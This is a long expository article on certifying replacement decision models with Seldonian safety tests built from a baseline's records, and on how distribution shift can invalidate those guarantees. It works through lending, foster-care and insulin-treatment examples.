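# When a replacement model is certified safe on data from the model it replaces: distribution shift and the validity of safety constraints

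## How records from a deployed model are used to certify its replacement

Banks, hospitals and universities use machine-learning models to predict things about people, and then act on the predictions. A bank, for example, uses a model to predict whether an applicant will repay, and then lends or refuses. If the bank records every prediction and what happened to the applicant afterwards, it can later use those records to search for a better model without trying the candidates out on anyone. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation, which means estimating the effects of using one model from records collected while another was in use. Some researchers have developed procedures with safety guarantees, which approve a new model only if there is strong statistical evidence that it meets a stated condition, for example that the average savings of one group of borrowers will not fall below a set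 level.

The replacement model is certified on past records but will be used on future cases. By then, different people may arrive, or the same decision may have different consequences for them. Statisticians call either change distribution shift, and it can cause a guarantee that was sound for the recording period to fail in use. How badly the guarantee fails depends on what changed and on how the designer wrote the safety constraint.

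### The dates between baseline and replacement

Suppose a bank uses one model, the deployed baseline β, through 2022 and 2023 while it gathers records. It cares about each applicant's savings rate two years after the decision, so the last savings figure comes in at the end of 2025. Early in 2026, the bank searches for a replacement model, finds a candidate, π, and tests it. It puts π into use that July. The first applicants whom π affects reach their two-year mark in July 2028.

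So on the day of release, the decisions behind the certificate are between two and a half and four and a half years old, and the consequences it covers are still two years away. The world can change during the recording window, between the last record and the release, and for as long as π stays in use. A faster outcome, such as a click on an advertisement, shrinks the first part of this gap to days but doesn't shorten the last part. Applying the certificate across the whole gap relies on the assumption of stationarity, which means that the process that generates applicants and consequences is the same during recording and deployment.

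### The Seldonian framework

*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) proposed a general way to build guarantees of this kind, called the Seldonian framework after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The peer-reviewed version, *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), added classification to the preprint's regression and treatment-policy examples.

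An ordinary training algorithm searches for the model that scores best on some objective, such as accuracy. A user who also wants to avoid a certain harm can either forbid harmful models in advance or subtract a penalty from the objective. Forbidding harmful models requires knowing which ones they are, and choosing the right weight for the penalty requires facts about the data that the user seldom has.

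In the Seldonian framework the user supplies two things. One is a function g that measures the harm, scaled so that g(π) ≤ 0 means "acceptable"; this is the safety constraint. For the bank, g(π) could be τ minus the average savings rate that π causes in group A, where τ is the lowest average the bank will accept. The other is δ, the largest tolerable probability of failure. The designer of the training algorithm then has to prove that

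Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the data set, a is the algorithm and a(D) is the model that comes out. The user need not know the value of g for any model at all.

The probability in the guarantee comes only from the randomness of the data, since a given model either satisfies the constraint or violates it. With δ = 0.05, if a bank could redraw its entire set of records many times and run the procedure on each set, at most about 5 percent of the runs would return a model that violates the constraint. Thomas and colleagues take the averages inside g over the distribution from which the data came. Strictly, then, the bank's certificate concerns the applicants and the economy of 2022 to 2025, and it applies in 2028 only if that distribution is stationary.

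An accurate model trained on plenty of data can still favour one group over another, as an invented example in the 2017 preprint shows. Job applicants belong to two groups whose true ability averages +1 and −1, and a résumé score equals ability plus random noise. The most accurate possible prediction of ability is two-thirds of the score. On average, it underrates the first group by a third of a point and overrates the second by the same amount, a gap of 0.67. Thomas and colleagues point out that the gap remains even with infinite data, because minimising error and closing the gap are different goals.

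The pattern was similar on real data. The 2019 paper used records of 43,303 Brazilian university students to predict their grade averages from their scores on nine entrance exams. Three standard methods overrated men relative to women by 0.27 or 0.28 of a grade point. The Seldonian versions, which the researchers set to keep the gap within 0.05, had gaps of 0.03 or less but slightly larger errors overall.

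### Searching one part of the records and testing on the other

A typical Seldonian algorithm splits the records in two. In the regression algorithm of Thomas and colleagues, 20 percent go to the search and 80 percent to the safety test. The search picks one candidate that looks accurate and likely to pass. A candidate that narrowly passes on the search data often fails on fresh data, so the search deliberately overstates the uncertainty (the t-test version doubles the margin). The safety test then computes an upper confidence bound on g for that candidate, using only records the search did not use. If the bound is below zero, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns No Solution Found.

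The data are split because testing a candidate on the same data used to select it makes a false pass more likely. Suppose 20 candidates all violate the constraint, and a test wrongly passes each with probability 0.05. If the errors were independent, at least one candidate would pass with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent, and a search that favours passing candidates would tend to pick it. In general, the failure probability can be as high as δ times the number of models considered, and that number has no limit for a regression model with adjustable weights. When the test uses separate data, the candidate is fixed before the test begins, so the bound is valid for it.

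If the user names a short list of l candidates in advance, the algorithm can test each one on all the records at roughly δ/l instead of splitting the records. Thomas and colleagues did this in their simulated diabetes experiments. If an organisation runs the procedure k times, the upper bound on the chance of ever returning a violating model rises to kδ. For a bank that certifies a new model every month at δ = 0.05, that bound is 60 percent after a year. Thomas and colleagues left a version with one δ for the whole sequence to future work.

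When the algorithm returns No Solution Found, the baseline stays in use. The algorithm may return this because the constraint is impossible to meet or because there are too few records. The framework counts this answer as satisfying every constraint, so an algorithm that always returns it is Seldonian but useless. A more serious weakness is that this convention makes sense only where the baseline is tolerable. If conditions have changed since the recording period, the baseline may itself violate the constraint, and keeping it then allows the harm to continue.

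### Two upper bounds

The test needs a way to get from an average over m records to an upper bound on the true average. Thomas and colleagues use two. Hoeffding's inequality gives

sample mean + b·√( ln(1/δ) / (2m) ),

where b is the width of the range in which each measurement must lie. It holds for any distribution within that range, provided the records are independent draws from the same one. Student's t-test gives

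sample mean + (s/√m)·t,

where s is the standard deviation in the sample and t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, about 1.65 for δ = 0.05 and a large sample.

For 1,000 yes-or-no outcomes with a rate of 10 percent, Hoeffding's inequality adds 3.9 percentage points to the average, while the t-test adds 1.6. But the t-test assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which is only approximately true. Thomas and colleagues therefore call algorithms that rely on it "quasi-Seldonian", and they defend its use by pointing out that high-risk medical research uses the same test. Many practical results in this field come from quasi-Seldonian algorithms.

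In their classification experiments, they tested the guarantee by drawing 250 training sets at each of several sizes from the Brazilian records and measuring violations on other students from the same records. The Seldonian classifiers kept the failure rate below 5 percent under all five definitions of fairness. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, two methods that also aim at fairness but give no such guarantee, each produced unfair classifiers under at least one definition. This is good evidence for the guarantee as stated, but it provides no evidence about students from a later year, because the training and test students came from the same pool.

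### Estimating what the replacement would have caused

In the grade example, a student's recorded grades are the same whichever model the analyst tries out. A loan decision, however, affects what happens to the applicant. The bank knows how a refused applicant fared after being refused, but not how the same person would have fared with a loan, so it needs importance weights.

Let I be the recorded consequence, here the savings rate after two years. For each record, the weight is the ratio π/β of the probabilities that the two models give to the recorded prediction. The average of the weighted consequences under the baseline equals the plain average under the replacement:

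E under β [ (π/β)·I ] = Σ β·(π/β)·I = Σ π·I = E under π [ I ].

Weighting each record by the replacement's probability of the recorded decision divided by the baseline's cancels the baseline's probability from the average. Suppose that, for a certain kind of applicant, the baseline β approves with probability 0.3 and the replacement π would approve with probability 0.6. Each approved applicant in the records then counts 0.6/0.3 = 2 times, and each refused one counts 0.4/0.7 = 0.57 times. If approved applicants end up saving 10 percent of income and refused ones 4 percent, the average under the baseline is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8 percent. The weighted average is 0.3 × 2 × 10 + 0.7 × 0.57 × 4 = 7.6 percent, the same as the average the replacement would have produced, 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4.

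The cancellation requires β to be above zero wherever π is, which is called the support condition. A baseline that refused everyone with a credit score under 500 leaves no records of loans to such people, and weighting cannot replace the missing records. Taken literally, the condition means that records from a baseline with no randomness in its decisions cannot be used to evaluate any model that decides differently. Problems also arise when β is above zero but very small. If β approved with probability 0.01 and π approves with probability 0.6, each approval in the records gets a weight of 60, and a few people dominate the average. When a model makes a sequence of decisions, the weights multiply, so ten decisions with a weight of 2 each give a combined weight of 1,024.

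Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, stress that the variance of weighted estimates grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. They also object that the t-test assumes normality, which is false for weighted estimates when there are few records. Their method, which builds on earlier work by Laroche and others, relies less on weights. It copies the baseline's behaviour except where data are plentiful.

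In medicine and dialogue systems, records often show what someone decided but not the probability of that decision. Simão and colleagues estimate the probability of each action in a given situation as the share of that situation's occurrences in which the action was taken. They prove that a safety guarantee still holds when this estimate replaces the true probability, but with a higher failure probability and an extra allowance inversely proportional to the square root of the number of recorded sequences.

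All of this corrects only for π making the decisions that β used to make. The weights contain no information about who will apply in 2026 or how a loan will affect them.

### More records do not help against shift

In the lending example, suppose the bank requires an average savings rate of at least τ = 6, so that g(π) = 6 − 7.6 = −1.6 under the conditions of the recording period. Savings rates lie between 0 and 20 percent of income, and weights reach 2, so b = 40. If interest rates rise after the recording period and the savings rate of approved applicants falls from 10 percent to 5, the replacement's true average falls to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.6. The true value of g is then +1.4, which violates the constraint. The table gives the result of the safety test with δ = 0.05, assuming for simplicity that the sample average equals its expected value.

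| Records in the safety test | Hoeffding margin | Upper bound on g | Result | True g after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.90 | +3.30 | No Solution Found | +1.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.55 | −0.05 | π passes | +1.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.49 | −1.11 | π passes | +1.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.15 | −1.45 | π passes | +1.4 |

As the number of records grows, the margin shrinks towards zero and the bound approaches −1.6, which is correct for 2025 but off by 3 points in 2028. The bank with 100 records avoids this mistake only because it could not certify anything. More data of the old kind makes the bank more confident without reducing the error. A bound that allows for shift needs a term that does not shrink as m grows, and someone has to choose its size.

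### Four kinds of shift

*A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022) classifies shifts by which part of the data's distribution changes, and three of its categories are relevant here.

Covariate shift occurs when the mix of people changes but the consequences for each kind of person stay the same. For example, a bank opens an online branch and gets many more applicants with short credit histories, but they fare the same as similar applicants did before.

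Demographic shift is a change in the proportions of groups. In its pure form, the distribution within each group stays the same. Suppose that, under π, one group saves 8 percent on average and another saves 4 percent. If the first group's share of the population falls from 80 to 40 percent, the overall average falls from 7.2 to 5.6 percent. A constraint that the overall average be at least 6 percent would then fail, even though outcomes within each group are unchanged. A constraint on only the first group's average would be unaffected.

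Under concept shift, the same prediction for the same kind of person has different consequences, as with the rise in interest rates above. It is the hardest of the three shifts for an analyst to foresee, because application forms can look just as they did before. The evidence is in the outcomes, which in lending are not known until two years later.

Performative shift is defined by its cause, which is the deployed model itself. In the data, it may look like covariate shift or concept shift. Once π is in use, brokers learn which entries on the form lead to approval and coach their clients, so a given entry no longer means what it meant in the records. Releasing the model sooner does not avoid this, because the change begins with the release.

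Barrainkua and colleagues add that most shifts in real settings combine several kinds. If the bank knew next year's mix of applicants, it could reweight its records for covariate or demographic shift much as it does for the change of model, but it usually doesn't know the mix when it runs the safety test. In 2019, Thomas and colleagues listed as an open question whether bounds that tolerate covariate shift could give guarantees when future data differ slightly from the training data.

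### A fixed threshold or a comparison on the same date

It also matters whether the constraint compares the replacement with a fixed number or with the baseline. Earlier work by Thomas and others on digital marketing guaranteed, with probability at least 1 − δ, that a new model's performance would reach a constant chosen by the user. The constraint on savings of at least 6 percent has the same form. The 2019 treatment-policy algorithm instead requires the replacement to cause no more of the harm than the baseline would. For savings, that makes g(π) = E under β [ I ] − E under π [ I ]. Simão and colleagues also define safety relative to the baseline, with a small permitted shortfall, and their definition evaluates both models in the same environment.

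Change affects these constraints differently. The figures below are for the same example, with approval probabilities of 0.3 for the baseline and 0.6 for the replacement.

| Conditions after release | Savings if approved / refused | Average under β | Average under π | π at least 6? | π at least as good as β? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 10 / 4 | 5.8 | 7.6 | yes | yes |
| Everyone saves 3 points less | 7 / 1 | 2.8 | 4.6 | no | yes |
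| Loans help less | 5 / 4 | 4.3 | 4.6 | no | yes |
| Loans do harm | 2 / 4 | 3.4 | 2.8 | no | no |

A recession that lowers everyone's savings by the same amount invalidates the fixed threshold but not the comparison with the baseline, because the loss cancels when one model's result is subtracted from the other's. In this example, the replacement differs from the baseline only in approving more people, so it keeps its advantage as long as applicants benefit more from a loan than from a refusal.

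The comparison is therefore more robust, but it gives a weaker assurance. In the second row, the baseline has fallen to 2.8 and the replacement passes at 4.6, which would do little to reassure a regulator who cares whether borrowers can save at all. A replacement for a harmful baseline may do nearly as much harm and still satisfy the constraint. The comparison also has to rely on old records. The algorithm puts an upper bound on the baseline's past performance and a lower bound on the replacement's, and passes the replacement if its lower bound is not below the baseline's upper bound. Neither bound accounts for a change in how loans affect borrowers.

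## Loan and foster-care classifiers with constraints on delayed impact

The bank's constraint on savings two years after a decision is a constraint on delayed impact, meaning consequences that appear only months or years after a prediction. Most work on fair classification uses static criteria, which compare a model's predictions or errors across groups. An analyst can check a static criterion quickly on stored data, but checking delayed impact requires making decisions about real people and waiting for the results.

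### Equal lending rates that lower credit scores

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked whether static fairness criteria help the groups they are meant to protect. In their model, a bank decides on loans by credit score, and a known formula gives the average change in score that follows from a loan. To get the delayed impact on a group, they multiply the share of the group with each score by the probability of a loan and the average change at that score, then add up the results. The sum is the change in the group's mean score, which can improve, stagnate or decline.

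They ran the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They assumed that repaying a loan raises the borrower's score by 75 points and that defaulting lowers it by 150, so a loan raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank breaks even at a repayment chance of 80 percent. A bank that simply maximises profit therefore lends only to people whose scores are expected to rise.

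Liu and colleagues then required demographic parity, lending to the same share of Black and white applicants. The bank lent to so many Black applicants with poor chances of repaying that the group's average score fell. Equal opportunity, which equalises lending rates among people who would repay, did not lower it. When a default cost ten times the profit on a repaid loan, neither criterion lowered the group's average score.

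These results depend on the formula that links loans to scores, and Liu and colleagues say the value of regulating by outcomes depends on its accuracy. They also limit the analysis to a single period, because over longer periods background economic conditions might matter more than the bank's decisions.

### A constraint on the impact itself

Few banks have a reliable formula for how a loan changes someone's finances. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, replaced the formula with records. Their algorithm, ELF (short for Enforcing Long-term Fairness), is a Seldonian classification algorithm that learns from the consequences of a deployed baseline's predictions. Each record contains a person's features and group, the correct label, the baseline's prediction and the impact I that followed. For group A, the safety constraint is

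g(π) = τ − E under π [ I | group A ],

where larger values of I are better. ELF looks for the most accurate model that it can show, with probability at least 1 − δ, to satisfy g(π) ≤ 0.

*Beyond Prediction* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) presents a revised version called THEIA, which constrains a harm R instead of a benefit. The constraint is g(π) = E[R] − τ, the same as before with the sign reversed. The paper also applies the idea more widely. On a social media platform, for instance, R could be how often a user interacts with extremist content after seeing the posts that a model selected.

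In both papers' experiments, τ is the average impact on the group in the baseline's records. Because τ does not change when conditions do, the constraint holds the replacement to a fixed threshold rather than comparing it with the impact the baseline would have under the new conditions.

The recorded average is also only an estimate of the baseline's true average. If savings rates have a standard deviation of 5 points and the group has 400 records, the standard error of τ is 0.25 points. The guarantee does not account for this error, so a model that meets the guarantee could still be slightly worse than the baseline.

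### The search and the safety test

ELF and THEIA use the search and safety test described in the previous section, with 60 percent of the records for the search and 40 percent for the test. They apply both to weighted impacts:

1. For each model that the search tries, compute τ − (π/β)·I for every search record from group A. The average of these values plus the doubled margin is a forecast of the bound that the model would get in the safety test.
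2. Give the model a cost. If the forecast is below a small negative number, the cost is the model's classification error. Otherwise, it is the largest error of any model plus the forecast, which steers the search towards models that are more likely to pass.
3. Take the model with the lowest cost, compute τ − (π/β)·I on the records held back, and run the safety test on those values.

With several constraints, the algorithm calculates a bound for each and returns the model only if all of them pass. If one group has too few records, its bound will be wide and the algorithm will return No Solution Found, so it cannot approve a model based on the larger group's data alone. Weber and colleagues prove the guarantee for each constraint separately, at its own δ. A joint guarantee follows because the candidate is fixed before the safety test. If the candidate violates any constraint, it can be returned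 only if the test of that constraint wrongly passes it. With δ = 0.1 for every constraint, the chance of returning a model that violates at least one is therefore also at most 0.1.

Importance weights can make estimates erratic, but Weber and colleagues argue that two features of their setting prevent this. Each person receives only one prediction, so the weights do not multiply over a sequence. And a candidate that differs greatly from the baseline gets large weights, which widen its confidence interval, so it usually fails the safety test. Weber and colleagues also consider the support condition easy to meet, because many standard classifiers give every answer some probability. But such classifiers meet the condition only if the organisation draws its decisions at random from those probabilities instead of applying a cut-off.

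### The step in the proof that needs unchanged consequences

The safety test relies on the weighted average of old impacts being an unbiased estimate of the replacement's impact. The previous section treated the consequence of each decision as a fixed number. The papers treat it as a random variable, which makes the critical assumption easier to see.

Let x be everything recorded about a person, ŷ the prediction and i the impact. Each sum below is over all combinations of x, ŷ and i.

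E under β [ (π/β)·I | A ]

= Σ Pr(x | A) · β(x, ŷ) · Pr(i | x, ŷ, under β) · [π(x, ŷ)/β(x, ŷ)] · i

= Σ Pr(x | A) · π(x, ŷ) · Pr(i | x, ŷ, under β) · i

= Σ Pr(x | A) · π(x, ŷ) · Pr(i | x, ŷ, under π) · i

= E under π [ I | A ].

The first line of the expansion splits the probability of a record into three factors: the chance of meeting such a person, the chance that the baseline makes this prediction, and the chance that this impact follows. In the next line, β cancels. What remains is a hybrid in which the replacement makes the predictions but the impacts still come from the baseline's period of use. The line after that swaps the baseline's distribution of impacts for the replacement's. Nothing in the algebra justifies the swap. It is an assumption about the world:

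Pr(i | x, ŷ, under β) = Pr(i | x, ŷ, under π).

Weber and colleagues list this as Assumption 2 in the 2022 paper. The 2025 proof uses the same equation and describes it as a general property of the setting.

The proof also assumes that x has the same distribution among the people in group A whom the replacement judges as among those whom the baseline judged, because the factor Pr(x | A) stays the same from the first line to the last. Neither paper lists this among its assumptions, though it is part of the general requirement that the world has not changed. If group A later includes more young applicants or more people without savings, the estimate can be wrong even when the swap is valid.

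### A different model and a different year

Weber and colleagues justify the swap by saying that an impact depends on the decision, not on how someone arrived at it. If an applicant gets a loan, the effect on their savings is the same whether a neural network or some other kind of classifier predicted that they would repay. This claim is about two models at the same moment, whereas stationarity means that the same decision about the same kind of person has the same consequences in 2028 as in 2023.

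Either claim can be false while the other is true. When interest rates rise, as in the previous section's example, the type of classifier still makes no difference, but the old impacts no longer represent the new ones.

Conversely, replacing the model can immediately change the impact of a given prediction, even in a stable economy. In many organisations, an employee makes the decision and the prediction only informs it. If loan officers trust the replacement more than they trusted the baseline, they may overrule it less often, so the same prediction leads to different treatment. The impact could also change if a foster-care agency with a fixed budget gives financial aid to young people whom a model predicts will find work. A replacement that makes this prediction more often would leave less money for each recipient.

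The equation does not refer to time, but the baseline and the replacement are in use at different times, so it holds for a real deployment only if both claims are true. The explanation about types of classifier supports only one of them. Weber and colleagues state the other under "Limitations and future work" in the 2022 paper, writing that the guarantee holds only if the world has not changed between when the data were collected and when the new model is deployed.

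They add that this assumption, though common in machine learning, may be unnatural for delayed impact, because changes can build up over the years it takes to observe an outcome. How a model's predictions affected a group of people ten years ago may be a poor guide to their effect today. The constraint is worth having because it concerns how people fare in the long run, but this also means the evidence is old. A bank could shorten the wait by measuring savings after six months, but the guarantee would then cover an outcome it cares about less.

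### Foster-care records with a simulated impact

The main experiment in both papers concerns young people in foster care in the United States. The data come from the National Data Archive on Child Abuse and Neglect, with one source covering demographic details and time in care, and another covering education, finances and well-being during the move to adulthood. The classifier uses five attributes to predict whether a person will have a full-time job after leaving the programme. In 2022, Weber and colleagues resampled the job labels so that employment depended on race as well as on the other attributes. The baseline is a logistic regression.

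The records do not show how the predictions of such a classifier affected anyone, so the researchers generated the impacts with a formula. Written as a benefit, it is

I = α·ŷ + (1 − α)·N,

where ŷ is 1 if the model predicts a job and 0 if not, and N is random noise. The noise is centred on 2 for white youths and on 1 for Black youths, with a wider spread for Black youths. The idea is that a young person predicted to find work is more likely to receive financial aid. The number α sets how much the prediction matters: at α = 1 the impact depends on nothing else, and at α = 0 the prediction has no effect. The algorithm sees the resulting impacts but not the formula.

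Two constraints, one for each race, each required the average impact on that group to be at least as good as in the baseline's records, with δ = 0.1. The researchers ran 500 trials and checked the returned models on a much larger data set the algorithms had not used. They varied α in steps of 0.1 and reported α = 0.9 as the representative case.

In the 2025 results, THEIA never returned a model that violated either constraint in 500 trials, so its true failure rate is probably below about 0.6 percent, far under the permitted 10 percent. The researchers compared it with Fairlearn, Fairness Constraints and quasi-Seldonian algorithms, all of which enforced static criteria, and with plain logistic regression. These methods always violated at least one constraint and satisfied the other occasionally at best. In 2022, they always violated the constraint for Black youths.

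With little data, THEIA's models were about 90 percent accurate and the others slightly better, but the gap closed as the data grew. An additional constraint required accuracy of at least 75 percent. THEIA returned a model in 90 percent of trials once it had 12.5 percent of the available data. By comparison, ELF had reached 91 percent with 4,096 records in 2022. The quasi-Seldonian algorithms often returned a model with less data, but their models did not satisfy both constraints.

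When α was close to zero, THEIA returned models less often, and their accuracy fell from 95 to 90 percent. This is expected, because as α approaches zero, predictions affect the average impact less and the noise grows.

Under this formula, the average impact for each race is α times the share of people predicted to find a job, plus a constant that no model can influence. Apart from sampling error, a model therefore satisfies the constraint whenever it predicts a job for at least as large a share of that group as the baseline did. A static criterion such as demographic parity allows both groups' shares to fall below the baseline's, so it is not surprising that the other methods failed. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that no existing method was a direct competitor. A comparison with a version of THEIA that lacked the safety test would have been more informative, because it would have shown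 how many bad models the test rejects.

The 2022 experiment used the same formula to generate impacts in the training records and in the evaluation. It tested whether importance weights and confidence bounds can handle a change of model and a limited number of records, and they did. It could not have revealed a problem with old data, because the formula never changed and so none of the data were out of date.

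### A loan experiment with a changed world

In 2025, Weber and colleagues added an experiment that does include a change over time. It uses data on 250,000 loan applicants, including their age, income, debts and late payments. The classifier predicts whether a client will fall more than 90 days behind on a payment. The impact is on the client's financial well-being, with one constraint for each of two age groups, again with δ = 0.1.

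The simulated impact is more complicated than in the foster-care experiment. Extra income brings less benefit as income rises, so the effect of a loan depends on the client's income. The noise differs by age, to reflect that some clients have steadier jobs or family who can help them.

In the scenario the researchers describe, major changes in society alter the link between predictions and impacts after the baseline is deployed and before a replacement is sought. They present it as a test of robustness to changes that occur after the training data are collected. THEIA returned a model in every trial once it had 0.4 percent of the available data, and every model it returned satisfied both constraints. Its models were at least as accurate as those from the other methods. Fairlearn and logistic regression always returned a model, but none satisfied both constraints.

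This result is encouraging, but it is hard to know how much weight to give it because the paper doesn't give a formula for the impacts in this experiment or the size or direction of the shift. Its theorems assume that all the records come from one unchanging distribution, so they cannot explain the success if the records predate the change. If the recorded impacts already reflected the new conditions, the data were not out of date and the ordinary guarantee applied.

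Any test with a single shift is also limited in what it can establish, because an algorithm that has only old records will return the same model whatever happens next. That model will satisfy the constraint if the change is mild or happens to favour the model, and will violate it if the change is large enough in the wrong direction. A more informative experiment would increase the shift step by step and report where the failures begin. Weber and colleagues seem to recognise that the problem remains open, since their conclusion suggests future research on links between predictions and impacts that change over time.

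### How much change a certified model can absorb

One can calculate the largest change under which a certified model is sure to still meet its constraint, although neither paper does so. Suppose the records show that applicants in group A save 6 percent of their income if the bank approves them and 4 percent if it declines them. The baseline approves 50 percent of them, so their average is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 5.0, and the bank sets τ to this value. The candidate approves 80 percent, so the average is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6.

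Suppose the confidence bound adds 0.4 to the estimate of g. The upper bound is then 5.0 − 5.6 + 0.4 = −0.2, so the candidate passes with a slack (distance below zero) of 0.2 points. The table gives the true averages with savings rates unchanged and after two possible changes.

| Conditions after release | Savings if approved / declined | Average under β | Average under π | π at least 5.0? | π at least as good as β? |
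|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 6 / 4 | 5.0 | 5.6 | yes | yes |
| Loans do harm | 3.5 / 4 | 3.75 | 3.6 | no | no |
| Everyone saves 1.5 points less | 4.5 / 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.1 | no | yes |

In the last row, the replacement violates the constraint that ELF certified, but returning to the baseline would lower average savings from 4.1 to 3.5 percent. An organisation that went back to its old model after every violation would make its applicants worse off in this case.

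To find the margins, let μ(x, ŷ) be the mean impact of prediction ŷ on a person x in the recording period, and let μ′(x, ŷ) be the mean after release. Assume that no mean moves by more than ε in either direction and that the mix of people stays the same. The replacement's average then changes by

average over x of Σ π(x, ŷ) · [μ′(x, ŷ) − μ(x, ŷ)],

where the sum runs over the possible predictions. Each difference is at most ε in size, and the probabilities π(x, ŷ) add up to 1 for each person, so the whole change is at most ε. The true g therefore rises by at most ε. Whenever the upper bound was valid, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ, the fixed-threshold constraint still holds as long as ε is no larger than the slack. Here that means ε ≤ 0.2.

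Now suppose that the bank had certified that the replacement does at least as well as the baseline on the same date. The advantage of the replacement over the baseline changes by

average over x of Σ [π(x, ŷ) − β(x, ŷ)] · [μ′(x, ŷ) − μ(x, ŷ)],

which is at most ε times the average of Σ |π − β|. In the example, this sum is |0.8 − 0.5| + |0.2 − 0.5| = 0.6, so the advantage can shrink by at most 0.6ε. The recorded advantage is 0.6. With the same half-width of 0.4, the bank can be confident of an advantage of at least 0.2, and the constraint survives as long as 0.6ε ≤ 0.2, or ε ≤ 0.33.

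Using the same half-width for the advantage is reasonable, because the estimate of the advantage varies less from sample to sample than the estimate of the replacement's average, so its interval should be no wider. To estimate the advantage directly, the bank would multiply each recorded impact by π/β − 1, which is 0.6 for approved applicants and −0.6 for declined ones. To estimate the replacement's average, it multiplies the impacts by 1.6 for approved applicants and 0.4 for declined ones.

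Some constraints compare groups instead of models, such as one Weber and colleagues describe that limits the gap between the average impacts on groups A and B. This constraint is more sensitive to distribution shift, because one group's average can rise by ε while the other's falls by ε, widening the gap by up to 2ε.

### What staying close to the baseline buys

The sum of |π − β| measures how many decisions the replacement changes. A shift in the consequences of decisions affects the comparison only through these changed decisions, because it affects both models equally where they treat people alike. For a given certified advantage, a candidate that changes fewer decisions can therefore withstand a larger shift.

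Suppose another candidate raises the approval rate by only 10 percentage points, all among people for whom a loan adds 6 points to savings. Its average gain is the same 0.6 points, but the sum of |π − β| is only 0.2. With the same half-width, it can withstand ε = 1.0, three times as much as the candidate that approves 80 percent.

Moving closer to the baseline doesn't have this effect if the changed decisions are chosen no better than before. A model that approves 55 percent of applicants at random gains only 0.1 points in the recorded conditions, and its advantage shrinks in proportion to the distance as it gets closer to the baseline. But when loans do harm, as in the second row of the table, it falls only 0.025 points short of the baseline, compared with 0.15 for the model that approves 80 percent.

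Keeping the replacement close to the baseline does not help with a fixed threshold either, because the constraint then depends on the average result of all decisions, including those on which both models agree. Even a replacement identical to the baseline would violate the constraint if savings fell slightly, since it starts exactly at the threshold.

Weber and colleagues describe rejecting distant candidates as a way to control the variance of their estimates. It may also have given some protection against distribution shift, but that protection weakens as records accumulate, because the intervals shrink and candidates further from the baseline can pass.

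### Building a margin into the test

A shift smaller than the margin cannot break the corresponding constraint, but a larger one does not necessarily break it, because both margins allow for the worst pattern of change. For the fixed threshold, this is a fall of ε in everyone's savings. For the comparison with the baseline, it is a fall of ε for approved applicants and a rise of ε for declined ones. Real changes rarely follow the worst pattern exactly. In the last row of the table, savings fall by 1.5 points, more than four times the margin of 0.33, but the replacement still beats the baseline because everyone lost the same amount.

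The margins also allow for sampling error that may not have occurred. If the replacement's true average in the recorded conditions was 5.6, it could lose 0.6 points before falling below the threshold, although the bank could be confident only that it could lose 0.2.

Once models' forecast bounds are far enough below zero to pass, ELF and THEIA compare them only on accuracy, so they may well choose a model that barely satisfies the constraint. A bank that wants to withstand a shift of size ε against a fixed threshold can require the upper bound to be below −ε instead of below zero.

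To certify the candidate in the example against a shift of 0.5 points, the bank would have to reduce the half-width from 0.4 to 0.1. The half-width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, so this would take about 16 times as many records. Against a shift of more than 0.6 points, no number of records would be enough, and the bank would need a better candidate.

The bank also has to choose ε, and it cannot predict the future from a single batch of old records. It may be able to forecast from a trend if the records cover a long enough period. If the replacement model changes how applicants behave, ε depends on which model the bank releases.

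The longer the wait for outcomes, the smaller the annual decline in savings rates needed to use up the slack. In the previous section's timetable, the recorded decisions date from 2022 and 2023, and the replacement goes into use in July 2026, about three and a half years after the midpoint of those decisions. If savings rates fall steadily, a decline of 0.06 points a year would use up a slack of 0.2 by the release date. If the bank had measured savings after six months, it could have used two years of decisions ending in mid-2025. The midpoint would then be two years before release, and the same slack would cover a decline of 0.1 points a year.

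## Diabetes treatment and product recommendations under gradual change

If savings rates fall a little every year, a bank could see the trend in its records and allow for it by extending it to the release date. The safety tests described so far don't use the order of the records. They average over the whole recording period, so a model whose results went from excellent to poor gets the same estimate as one with mediocre results throughout.

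In *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020) replaced the average with a forecast. Their algorithm, SPIN, follows the Seldonian template but handles problems in which a model makes a series of decisions, usually described mathematically as Markov decision processes (MDPs). In one example, insulin treatment, each day is an episode of 1,440 one-minute steps. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1.

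Let ρ(π, i) be the average return that model π would get in episode i. If the records end at episode k, SPIN aims to ensure that

Pr( ρ(π, k + h) ≥ ρ(β, k + h) ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where β is the baseline, such as the dosage a doctor first prescribed. The replacement must do at least as well as the baseline on the same date, and that date lies h episodes in the future.

### Why arbitrary change rules out a guarantee

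Chandak and colleagues point out that if the environment can change in any way, a model's future return could be anywhere between the best and worst possible values, whatever the records contain.

Two hypothetical worlds show how severe this is. They are identical up to episode k, after which the first continues as before and every reward in the second changes sign. The records up to episode k are the same in both, so an algorithm using them returns the same models with the same probabilities. Any replacement that performs better than the baseline in one world performs worse in the other. To keep its failure rate at or below δ in both worlds, the algorithm must return replacements that perform differently from the baseline in at most 2δ of its runs. With δ = 0.05, it would have to return the baseline, or a model that performs equally well, at least 90 percent of the time, however many records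 it had.

### A bound on how fast performance can move

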